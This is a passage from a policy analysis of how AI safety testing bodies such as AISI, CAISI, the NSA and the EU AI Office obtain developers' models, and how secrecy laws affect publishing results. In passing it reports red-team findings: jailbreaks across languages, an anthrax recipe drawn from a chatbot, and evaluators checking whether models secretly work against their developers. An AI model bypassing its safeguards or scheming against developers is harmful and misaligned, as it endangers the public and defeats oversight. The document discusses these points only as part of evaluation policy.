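If AISI moved into GCHQ, it would no longer need another agency to share secrets about hackers and hostile influence campaigns. It would still depend on the Atomic Weapons Establishment for nuclear secrets and on Dstl for knowledge of chemical and biological weapons. GCHQ's secrecy requirements would also apply to all of AISI's work. Under the present rules, even researchers on loss of control, whose work involves hardly any secrets, would need British citizenship and the highest clearance.

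An American version, with CAISI inside the NSA, would run into the same difficulty, because the most sensitive nuclear knowledge is in the Energy Department. The department's NNSA has already shared some of that knowledge in a usable form with a private company, and sharing it with another part of the government should be easier.

The best argument for moving any testing into an intelligence agency concerns cyberattacks. Bomb physics changes slowly, so a list of warning signs that took more than a year to write is still useful when it arrives, but hackers' abilities change much faster. A tester who gets a summary of the intelligence months later may be testing for outdated attacks. Tests on the government's own classified networks also have to happen where those networks are. These are reasons to put a small cyber team inside GCHQ or the NSA, or to give cleared AISI staff desks there. They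 are not reasons to move the people who study persuasion or deceptive models. A civilian institute can also require the highest clearance for only some of its staff, as AISI already does for its chemical and biological team.

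## How each arrangement affects access to developers' models

Government testers in Britain and the United States, even those with security clearances, depend on developers agreeing to share unreleased models, which developers can generally keep to themselves. Supporters of placing institutes within security agencies expect developers to trust an agency that can guard what it receives, while critics expect them to be wary of giving a product to spies. Events in 2026 offer little support for either view, because developers' decisions that year seem to have depended more on what the White House might do to them than on which agency was asking.

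### Executive Order 14409 step by step

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Its third section, which takes up about a page of the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals with access to models. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create a secret test of hacking skill and a voluntary scheme around it. The scheme works like this:

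1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark for models' cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
2. The NSA's director decides whether a particular model meets the threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science and technology adviser and the head of CISA.
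3. A developer may ask the government, while it is still building a model, whether that model will get the label.
4. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The terms have to protect the developer's secrets and intellectual property.
5. The developer and the government choose those trusted partners together.
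6. Nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

The 30-day period ends when trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, get the model. The public may have to wait longer. If a developer gave its partners another month to fix their software, the public would wait two months in total.

Release schedules seem to have influenced the length of the window more than testers' needs did. A draft in May allowed 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump rejected that draft hours before he was due to sign it. The final version allowed 30 days. Trump's adviser David Sacks called the reduction a "game changer" because companies could comply without delaying new models. Still, 30 days is about 21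 working days, roughly as long as the best-treated outside evaluators have had.

"You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," wrote Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, an American technology policy group, in a post quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). The order's text supports him, since the director's decision does not require the developer's consent. The developer may never see the benchmark. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a company would need some other law to contest the label in court.

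His objection matters less for a model that nobody outside the company has. Before release, the NSA cannot benchmark a model without access to it, so the label mostly depends on the developer volunteering the model. After release, the agency can buy access like any other customer. The order attaches no penalty to the label. The label might even help sales, because CISA is supposed to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate. But it could also make a model a target for restrictions under other laws.

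The ban on compulsory licensing is a smaller concession than it looks. Trump could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute, according to Just Security, an American legal website, and the order does not invoke one. The government can still put informal pressure on developers without a statute. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's client alert, warns that voluntary schemes tend to become the expected standard, especially once competitors join. It also lists reasons to hesitate, such as criteria that a company cannot see and the commercial advantage that early access gives to whoever counts as a trusted partner.

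The order does not specify whether the NSA gets a model with its safeguards removed, or any information about how the model was trained. The Congressional Research Service expects participants to face more probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of attacks on its safeguards. It adds that collecting these details in federal systems would give hackers a new target. The agencies finished the scheme's detailed terms in August but did not publish them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

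That month the White House told developers that the scheme would leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), thought the scheme "was never going to be the right tool" for them. Testers lose only the weeks of access before release, which was a small loss with Kimi K3 because AISI and CAISI assessed it quickly.

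Kosiba said in August that he wanted access to "all the models", which goes well beyond the order. Defense One reported that the NSA was then in extensive talks with leading developers. Under a presidential directive from June, intelligence and defence agencies had to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with industry and get the best models to their staff without delay. A developer hesitant about the testing scheme therefore has to consider that the agency asking may also be a valuable customer.

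### What CAISI and AISI get by agreement

CAISI has agreements with five developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. CAISI often gets models with their safeguards reduced or removed, but it has not said how long it can use them or whether it learns how the developer trained them.

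When CAISI announced the new agreements, NIST described CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing. Four weeks later, Trump's order gave developers a second one, the NSA. Both cover hacking, so a company could end up giving the same model to CAISI for a broad evaluation and to the NSA for a narrow one, on different terms.

AISI also gets models with their safeguards off, but has no legal right to any of them. Anthropic's 2025 account of what it gave the two institutes mentions no training data or code. Such access is enough to test whether a criminal can get past the safeguards, but less helpful for studying loss of control.

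AISI's dependence on goodwill became a bigger problem in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give it their new models until American authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request came from Cairncross's office, and a senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems first (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). AISI did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which the company said was available only to certain American organisations. But it did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, so it has not lost all access.

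Moving AISI into GCHQ might not have got it the model any sooner. The official described a policy on sharing with American partners in general, with no obvious exemption for intelligence agencies. An advocate could still argue that the Americans would trust GCHQ with a model they kept from a civilian institute, because GCHQ and the NSA have shared secrets for decades. The formal rules are also unclear. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks whether the American scheme prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

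### What the law gives the European Union

The EU can legally require companies to give it access to their models. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, mainly through its AI Office. Articles 91 to 93 let it demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. It may request access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

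Developers must also keep technical documentation for the AI Office on how they trained a model and what data they used. Formally, this gives the office deeper access than AISI or CAISI has, even though no signals intelligence agency supports it. A government can therefore get access to models by passing a law, wherever it puts its testers.

The weakness of the European route is timing, because the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Developers of the most powerful models have to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will meet the Act's threshold, so the AI Office may learn early that a model exists. But it may have to wait for the release to test the model, and a company could avoid the test by not selling the model in Europe. Compulsion may also make developers less candid. Their engineers will probably tell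 a visiting research partner about weak spots that their lawyers would leave out of a reply to a regulator.

### What developers give private evaluators

Some of the deepest known access has gone to organisations outside government. METR, an American non-profit that studies what AI agents can do, ran a pilot in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company let METR use the most capable models it had internally and read their raw reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. In October Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff much the same access as its own employees, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

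OpenAI has given outsiders early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. In November 2026 it signed agreements with four evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that their access can extend beyond finished models to source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the engineers responsible, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo Research will check whether models could secretly work against their developers, and will see unreleased models and records of past interventions. Goodfire will analyse models while OpenAI trains them. METR will study alignment and monitoring in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests.

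Companies probably find it easier to give access to a non-government evaluator such as METR than to a government, because they keep more control. They agree the scope with the evaluator, can remove confidential material from reports, and can end the arrangement. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but it depends on the companies for access and free use of the models (METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*). METR lists three assessments as having had no company involvement, all of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family.

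Political pressure helped to secure this access. OpenAI linked its programme to an accord on AI that leading companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists outside auditors as one of the accord's four layers of control and notes that the accord has no formal enforcement, though Trump called it "morally binding". The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

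| Tester | Before public release? | Safeguards removed? | Training details? | Time with the model | Why developers agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA, under the June order | Yes, if the developer joins | Not public | Not public | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get it | Nominally voluntary; fear of other restrictions; hope of sales |
| CAISI | Yes | Often | Not public | Not public | Voluntary agreements; government expertise |
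| AISI | Often, though the US now wants to review models first | Often | No right to them | Varies by model | Voluntary agreements; useful findings |
| EU AI Office | Generally not | The Commission can ask | Yes, by law | The Commission sets the deadline | Law and fines |
| Private evaluators | Yes, sometimes during training | Depends on the agreement | Some | Weeks or longer | Agreements; public and political pressure |

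### When agreement stops being voluntary

Until June 2026, developers in Britain and the United States mostly cooperated because it suited them. They got free testing by people who knew about weapons and hostile states, and they could tell customers that a government had examined their models. The American government also had contracts, which can put a model on an agency's computers, but usually after release and on terms the company has some say in.

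On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed his order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic had to withdraw both. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban chaotic and saw it as a possible preview of how the order would work. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a report from Amazon about a way past the models' safeguards apparently triggered the ban, and officials had applied no formal test or agreed threshold. The government allowed the models back on 1 July.

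OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it first released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news", and the company objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default" (RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026)). The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

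Officials were also taking over the choice of who got early access to new models. Anthropic and OpenAI had made that choice themselves, through programmes for companies that defend important software. Two people told CNBC that the White House was making it by mid-July, according to a report that ChinaTechNews republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

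Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the liberal Center for American Progress two months before his Lawfare article, argues that these steps amount to a licence. Critics on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the order a system of involuntary approval. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and he wants presidents to have a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review. He objects that Trump took such a power without any of those limits.

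The description fits the two companies involved, but Conner overstates the case a little when he writes that the administration is punishing companies for not complying with its requests. Nobody has shown that Anthropic lost its models for refusing to join the NSA's scheme, which did not exist in June. No large American developer is known to have turned the scheme down, so it is unclear what would happen to one that did. The clearest sign of what officials intend is a remark by Emil Michael, vice chair of Trump's AI task force, that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*. Because a developer might sign up to avoid those controls, its signature is weak evidence that it trusts the NSA.

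### Do security ties deter developers?

Anthropic is the hardest test case, because no other developer has fallen out so badly with the American defence establishment. Early in 2026 it sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work. According to Conner, OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems a day after the government moved against Anthropic.

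The government made the designation under two laws, and the courts have split over it. In August a federal court in California found that one version was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models after delivery was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The appeals ruling could also affect access for testing, because it gives agencies a reason to insist on running models on computers that the developer cannot reach.

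Anthropic seems to care more about what an agency does with a model than about where the agency sits in government. The NSA is part of the military department that Anthropic was suing, yet it got special arrangements with the company and was using versions of Mythos experimentally, as Defense One noted, citing the New York Times. Anthropic had also worked with America's nuclear weapons specialists since 2024.

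Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June because of the government's own export controls, not because the developer shut the agency out. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reported that some analysts learned on a Friday that they would lose the model, though the agency may have kept earlier versions. The agency's red teams had relied on Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for Mythos. The administration later lifted the restrictions. A civilian tester that used the same programme could have lost access in the same way.

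Senator Warner's account of Mythos breaking into classified systems is disputed. An American official told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood the NSA's director, and that the work was an authorised exercise to test internal networks. The official's account still confirms that the NSA can try a model on networks where AISI cannot.

The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes OpenAI lobbying for CAISI in or before August 2026. This slightly strengthens the claim that intelligence agencies deter developers from sharing their models, since a company that feared the NSA might well want a stronger civilian alternative. But it might also want a better-funded partner or a single office to deal with, and CAISI's agreements allow classified tests with other agencies. The lobbying alone does not establish OpenAI's motive.

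The years before June 2026 are better evidence, because developers faced milder consequences for refusing then. Five developers signed agreements with CAISI, at least three of them on terms that allowed classified testing. AISI had an interim director from GCHQ when Anthropic gave it Mythos Preview. Moderate security ties do not seem to put developers off. It is unclear whether full absorption would, because no institute has tried it and the NSA's scheme began too soon after the export controls to be a fair test.

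Comparing the terms of access developers give each agency would help separate the effect of the tester's placement from that of the wider dispute. If a developer gave CAISI a model without safeguards but gave the NSA only the version with safeguards, in the same month and under the same White House, that would suggest the developer was wary of the NSA itself. If both agencies got the same version for the same length of time, placement would probably matter little. Neither the companies nor the agencies have published this information.

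Developers outside the United States may be warier. Ropes & Gray warns that a foreign company that submits a model to an American signals intelligence agency for a secret evaluation could alarm its own government about national security and control over data. A French developer, for example, would have to explain to the French government why the NSA had seen its best model first. CAISI could face some of the same suspicion because it shares its testing with other agencies, but it can offer an unclassified evaluation by a standards body.

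## How secrecy affects publication, outside checks and public trust

British and American law protects signals intelligence agencies from disclosure far more than it protects civilian departments. If government testers got a new model to break into a simulated bank and a journalist asked for the results, the reply would depend heavily on which office held them.

### One request, four offices

In Britain the journalist would first ask the Cabinet Office, AISI's parent department, which normally has 20 working days to answer under the *Freedom of Information Act 2000*. Officials can refuse on grounds of national security or a company's commercial interests, but in either case they must weigh the public interest in releasing the results. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator, explains the national security ground in *Section 24*. If refused, the journalist can complain to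 the ICO and then go to a tribunal. A stricter exemption for confidential information covers only what somebody outside the department supplied, so it might protect a developer's internal documents but would be hard to apply to AISI's own scores.

Different rules apply if GCHQ helped with the test. Section 23 of the Act exempts any information that a listed security body, such as GCHQ, supplied directly or indirectly, or that "relates to" such a body. Officials do not have to show that release would do harm. They also do not have to consider the public interest, except for some historical records, according to the ICO's *Section 23*. A minister can sign a certificate that counts as conclusive proof that the exemption applies.

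If the journalist sends the request to GCHQ itself, they have no right to an answer, because the Act does not apply to GCHQ, which includes the NCSC.

The US Freedom of Information Act covers both NIST and the NSA. NIST can withhold classified information, confidential commercial information, internal deliberations and anything another statute protects, but it must release whatever it can reasonably separate from that material. If a test was part of a formal research agreement with a company, a separate law lets NIST withhold commercially sensitive results for up to five years. CAISI's partnership with Scale AI, which produced the DualChem chemistry benchmark, is one such agreement, according to FedScoop.

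The NSA has its own statute, the National Security Agency Act of 1959, which provides that no law requires disclosure of "any function of the National Security Agency" or of information about its activities. Here too, the agency does not have to show that disclosure would cause harm. In 2012 a federal appeals court let it refuse to confirm or deny whether it had records of dealings with Google after hackers attacked the company. Testing a developer's model is just as clearly an NSA activity, so the journalist would probably get the same reply.

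Other American intelligence offices have less protection from disclosure. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, where Sean Cairncross wanted to put a testing centre, relies on a law that covers only intelligence sources and methods. Even that law can apply broadly. The Justice Department's *Project Priv. Surveillance Accountability Inc. v. ODNI* (2025) summarises a case in which the office withheld parts of a letter that two senators had written to its director.

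| Office with the file | Does freedom of information law apply? | Main obstacles | Committee that could ask instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet Office (AISI) | Yes | National security and commercial exemptions; section 23 for anything linked to GCHQ | A House of Commons select committee, usually in public |
| GCHQ | No | The journalist has no right to ask | The Intelligence and Security Committee, mostly in private |
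| NIST (CAISI) | Yes | Classified, commercial and internal material | The House science committee or the Senate commerce committee |
| NSA | Yes, on paper | The 1959 Act, which covers nearly everything the agency does | The House and Senate intelligence committees, mostly in private |

The committees can learn much more than a journalist, but they cannot always make it public. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee can examine GCHQ's secret work, but it sends its reports to the prime minister, who can have material removed if publishing it would damage the agencies' work. Its report on Russia reached Boris Johnson in October 2019 but was not published until July 2020. The results of a model test would be badly out of date after a nine-month delay. The committee is itself on the section 23 list, so a journalist cannot obtain its papers through a request to another department.

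American intelligence agencies must keep the two congressional intelligence committees informed of what they do. This is a real check, but the public rarely sees it working. Senator Warner's remark about Mythos breaking into classified systems is a rare case of a committee member speaking openly about a test. An unnamed official soon disputed the remark, and outsiders have no record that would show who was right.

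### What ties to GCHQ do to AISI's files

Section 23 can affect AISI even if it stays outside GCHQ. If the NCSC helps to design a cyber test, or GCHQ sends a note on which attackers might use the model, those papers relate to a listed body even though a civilian department holds them. Each new joint project with a listed body adds to the material that AISI's parent department can withhold without weighing the public interest. Dstl, the defence ministry's laboratory, is not on the list, so officials would normally still have to weigh the public interest before withholding papers on its joint work with AISI on chemical and biological risks.

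Officials can also refuse to say whether they hold any relevant information. In *Cabinet Office (Central Government)*, a 2022 decision, the ICO considered newspaper reports that a GCHQ team was working inside the Cabinet Office and advising the prime minister on threats from Covid-19. The ICO allowed the department to neither confirm nor deny that it had relevant information. According to the decision notice, the man who made the request argued that GCHQ could not claim national security over a health matter, since a pandemic has no enemy. AISI now belongs to the same department, and a question about GCHQ's part in a particular model test could easily get the same response.

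A refusal may not even reveal whether GCHQ was involved. The ICO's *How sections 23 and 24 interact* explains that the two exemptions cannot both apply to the same piece of information, so citing only one would indicate whether a security body was involved. Officials may therefore cite both without saying which applies.

But section 23 has limits, and the ICO expects officials to check whether they can separate out material whose link to a security body is too remote. A tribunal found that some of the government's legal advice on a British drone strike in Syria could be separated in this way, although other exemptions still kept it secret. AISI's scores on its own simulated network also look separable, and keeping them in a different document from anything GCHQ had contributed would help.

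### CAISI's reports after June 2026

CAISI mostly stopped publishing in June 2026, without any change in disclosure law. Unnamed people quoted in a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times republished, said that Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop about a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. They also said that the White House had made CAISI take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross's work and said the whole administration was working closely together, but she neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

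CAISI kept testing models for the government, according to the same people and two sources who spoke to Transformer in July. Officials presumably still received the results, though the reports were no longer made public.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, raised the halt on 30 June, earlier than the August date the Associated Press gives for Congress's questions about it. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) reproduces his letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser. His argument was about competition with China more than the public's right to know. He wrote that CAISI had published serious security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and that American businesses could use that research to avoid unsafe products. He asked for publication only "to the extent possible", which leaves the decision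 with the officials who had stopped it.

One clear exception came on 23 July, when NIST published the joint assessment by AISI and CAISI of Kimi K3's hacking skills. It named the Chinese models but not the American ones (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). On the test of flaws in Chrome, the leading American models averaged 76.2%, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 24.4% for another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Readers could see how far the Chinese models were behind, but a bank's security staff, who might want to know which American model an attacker would choose, could not find out. In April, AISI's own report on Mythos Preview had named the American models it compared. CAISI may have wanted the names left out this time, though neither institute appears to have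 explained the change.

Three weeks later Ro Khanna, the top Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, asked the commerce secretary to justify the halt. Khanna (2026) also complained that CAISI's latest evaluations, according to press reports, no longer covered whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to study this and to publish evaluations where appropriate. The Kimi K3 assessment could not resolve this complaint. Khanna set a deadline of 1 September. The department does not seem to have published a reply, and Khanna, as a member of the minority party, cannot issue a subpoena on his own.

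DualChem, released on 28 October, is at most a partial exception, because Scale AI published it and CAISI was only a partner. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. That is slightly too broad, given the July assessment, but no evaluation of a named American model appears to have come out since June. Anyone can check this on NIST's website, but the explanation still depends on anonymous sources.

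NIST had held back a finished AI study before the NSA got its new role. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes a testing exercise in which participants found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI systems. Meta's Llama, for example, would explain how to join a terrorist group when asked in Russian or Gujarati. The participants also found parts of NIST's own framework for judging AI risks too vague to use. NIST never published the report, reportedly for political reasons, so outsiders missed both the flaws in the products and a useful criticism of a government method. No intelligence agency seems to have been involved in withholding it.

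### The unpublished testing framework

The voluntary framework for reviewing models under the June order is also secret, and the benchmark that decides which models count as covered is classified. On 4 August officials told a handful of companies that they would not release the framework, according to unnamed people in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that would see the details. Semafor reported a worry in the industry that other developers might not volunteer for a review whose terms they had never read, in which case the secrecy would reduce the number of models the scheme covers.

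Congress was not told much either. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and other Senate Democrats asked for the administration's "current policy and approach to limiting access to advanced AI models", according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026). They addressed their letter of 3 August to six officials, including the secretaries of state, commerce and the treasury, but not to the NSA's director, who decides which models get the label.

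Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, requested the framework on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) lists the defendants as the national cyber director's office, the White House science office, the Commerce Department and the Treasury. The group wanted the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the scheme. It asked for unclassified records, but a White House spokesperson said in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean officials would "broadcast them to everyone".

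The government released 132 pages in mid-September. Gary Marcus, a writer and critic of the AI industry, got a copy and described the framework as "very partly" revealed (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. It and the government reached an agreement that month, but the administration still declined to release the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

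The refusal came in a letter of 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from a small website that tracks AI incidents and lawsuits, describes the letter and the list of withheld records that came with it. There are 30 records, 60 pages in all, and the government withheld every page:

- The framework itself, dated 31 July, is seven pages long. The government cites national security, internal deliberations and a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats.
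- A seven-page draft of the executive order, dated 24 May, is the record the government offers on the scheme's legal authority. It cites internal deliberations and legal privilege.
- The other 28 records are emails, and one letter, telling AI developers which trusted partners may have a covered model before release. The government says the names come from confidential customer lists.

The third reason is fairly strong, because a company's customer list is commercially valuable and hackers could use it to find where a powerful model is running. The reason does not apply to the framework's text, and it is hard to believe that all seven pages would help an attacker. The second item is perhaps the most troubling, because the government is answering a question about what law allows the scheme with a draft that nobody outside government may read. No court appears to have ruled on any of this yet.

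The emails begin on 25 June, one day before OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone. The list does not name the model, so the timing may be a coincidence. But it shows that, more than a month before officials finished the framework, they were telling developers which partners were cleared.

None of the four defendants is an intelligence agency, and they withheld everything without needing the NSA's 1959 Act. Civilian offices can use the ordinary exemptions to withhold nearly as much as the NSA could, but they have to list the records and defend each exemption before a judge. If the NSA had received the request, it could probably have declined to confirm that such records existed.

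CBS News reported in September that neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results of the reviews or reveal who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to disclose that his company had submitted its Astra model, and he called the process "productive". The public knows little else so far about how any review went.

Congress could require publication by law, as it has for weapons testing. The Pentagon's office for operational testing must post its annual reports online, but in August 2026 two Democrats in Congress complained that it had put the whole collection behind a login for holders of a Defense Department card. A defence official said foreign adversaries could use AI tools to piece together America's military weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).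 The collection includes material that had been public for years. A legal duty to publish therefore does not guarantee that reports will stay public, but it gave the two Democrats a specific breach to complain about, which Budd and Khanna lacked when they asked about CAISI.

### What AISI publishes and what it keeps

In February 2024, a year before the government changed its name, AISI wrote that it kept the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It aimed to publish a "select portion" of its results and to hold back proprietary, sensitive or national security information. In the same document, it reported that language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions had risen from about 5% to 60% in two years, but it did not publish the questions or name the models.

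The AI Security Institute has since become more open about its methods. In June 2026, as CAISI's reports were stopping, it released parts of its evaluation software for anyone to use. It also published a test, in five languages, of whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. The institute took longer to publish an overall picture of its findings. The *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* describes the report as the institute's first public analysis of trends, drawing on two years of testing.

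AISI's red team got an anthrax recipe out of a chatbot. The New York Times watched the work and agreed, for safety reasons, not to name the chatbot in its article, which The Star republished. Withholding the name makes sense while the developer is fixing the problem. After that, the public would benefit from knowing which product failed and whether the fix worked, but AISI has no published rule on when it will disclose such details.

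Developers publish some of AISI's findings in the safety documents they release with their models. Transformer learned from these documents that AISI had found flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. But the developers write the documents, so they can choose which findings to include and how to describe them.

AISI is clearly more open than CAISI has been since June, and far more open than the NSA. But no law requires AISI to publish its evaluations, and a minister could tell it to stop, as American officials told CAISI.

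### A critical report from a board led by GCHQ

The best evidence that a signals intelligence agency can oversee testing and still publish bad news comes from telecoms. In 2010 the Chinese company Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury under an agreement with the British government. Its staff examined the hardware and software that Huawei sold to British phone networks, looking for flaws that a hostile state could use. Huawei paid for the centre and employed the staff, who held British security clearances.

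In 2013 the Intelligence and Security Committee criticised this arrangement because Huawei was in effect paying for the checks on itself. The government responded by creating an oversight board early in 2014. Ciaran Martin, a senior GCHQ official, chaired it and remained chair when he became the first head of the NCSC. The other members came from government departments, British phone companies and Huawei. The board reported every year to the prime minister's national security adviser, and the government published a report each year from 2015 to 2021.

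The board's early reports were reassuring, but in 2018 it concluded that it could give only limited assurance that Britain was managing the risks from Huawei's equipment. In 2019 it found that Huawei had made no material progress on the problems raised the year before. The 2019 report described one product in which the centre had found 70 full copies of four different versions of the same encryption software, some of them old and insecure, which made it very hard to be sure that anyone had fixed a known flaw everywhere. The board also reported the NCSC's view that the defects came from poor engineering, not from interference by the Chinese state.

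These reports suggest that an intelligence agency's culture does not always prevent openness. Anyone could read them, and they embarrassed a large company that was paying for the tests. They were also unflattering to the government, which had let the phone networks buy the equipment.

Several things made this possible. The board had to report each year, so people would have noticed if it published nothing, and Parliament's committee had already shown interest. The evidence came from Huawei's own code, so GCHQ could describe bad engineering without exposing an agent or an intercepted message, and it could leave out the details an attacker would need. The phone companies needed findings they could use to decide what to buy. Huawei accepted this because it wanted to keep selling in Britain and had few other ways to win the government's trust.

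Most of these conditions could also exist for AI. A report on how a model behaved in a simulated network need not reveal any intelligence, and banks and hospitals need to know what attackers can do with the latest models. The developer's cooperation would be harder to secure. Britain could credibly threaten to keep Huawei out of its networks, but AISI relies on American companies' goodwill to see their models before release. The US government has asked two of those companies to delay AISI's access. The NSA would have more influence over the companies than Britain has, but it has no duty to publish anything.

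The Huawei centre is also a weaker precedent for full absorption than it may seem. GCHQ led the board, but other departments and the phone companies also had seats on it, and the testers worked for Huawei. On the scale of placement, this was steering by a security body. The centre ran for more than four years before the public saw a report on it, and publication began only after a parliamentary committee complained. If the NSA wanted to follow this example, it could start with a yearly unclassified report from a board that included outsiders.

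### What polls can say about trust

No published poll appears to cover whether an AI safety institute should belong to an intelligence agency, a civilian department or something in between. Existing polls cover related questions but cannot show how a particular placement would affect public trust.

The closest poll is a spring 2025 survey of about 3,100 American adults by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. It found that 72% wanted independent experts to run safety tests on AI, more than chose the government or the companies themselves. This doesn't clearly support a civilian institute, because "independent experts" could mean scientists at AISI, a university laboratory or a private evaluator such as METR. The result might equally count against a civilian institute such as CAISI, which is part of the government.

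Americans seem to expect little from government policy on AI. CBS News reported in September 2026 that nearly two-thirds thought it would probably not ensure that people use AI appropriately. The article did not give the sample or the exact question. Respondents may have been thinking of jobs, deepfakes or President Trump, so the figure does not show how secrecy affects public trust.

British opinion is more favourable to official powers. In a survey of about 3,500 people in late 2024, for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 88% thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that risked serious harm to the public. The question did not cover who should test the product first.

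Pollsters ask about the NSA less often than about the CIA or the FBI, and the most useful results are more than ten years old. After Edward Snowden's leaks in June 2013, the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether they approved of the government collecting telephone and internet data to fight terrorism. Approval fell from 50% in July 2013 to 40% in January 2014, when the sample was about 1,500 adults. But in a survey of similar size in January 2015, about half of Americans had a favourable view of the NSA. People can apparently dislike a secret programme and still think well of the agency that runs it. It is unclear whether they would feel the same about a secret verdict on a chatbot they use every day.

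A survey experiment could test fairly cheaply whether people's trust in a model depends on which agency tested it. Researchers would describe the same model and test result to everyone, tell half of them that the NSA had done the testing and half that NIST had, and ask whether they would trust the model. They could also vary whether the tester had published its methods, which would separate distrust of intelligence agencies from distrust of secrecy.

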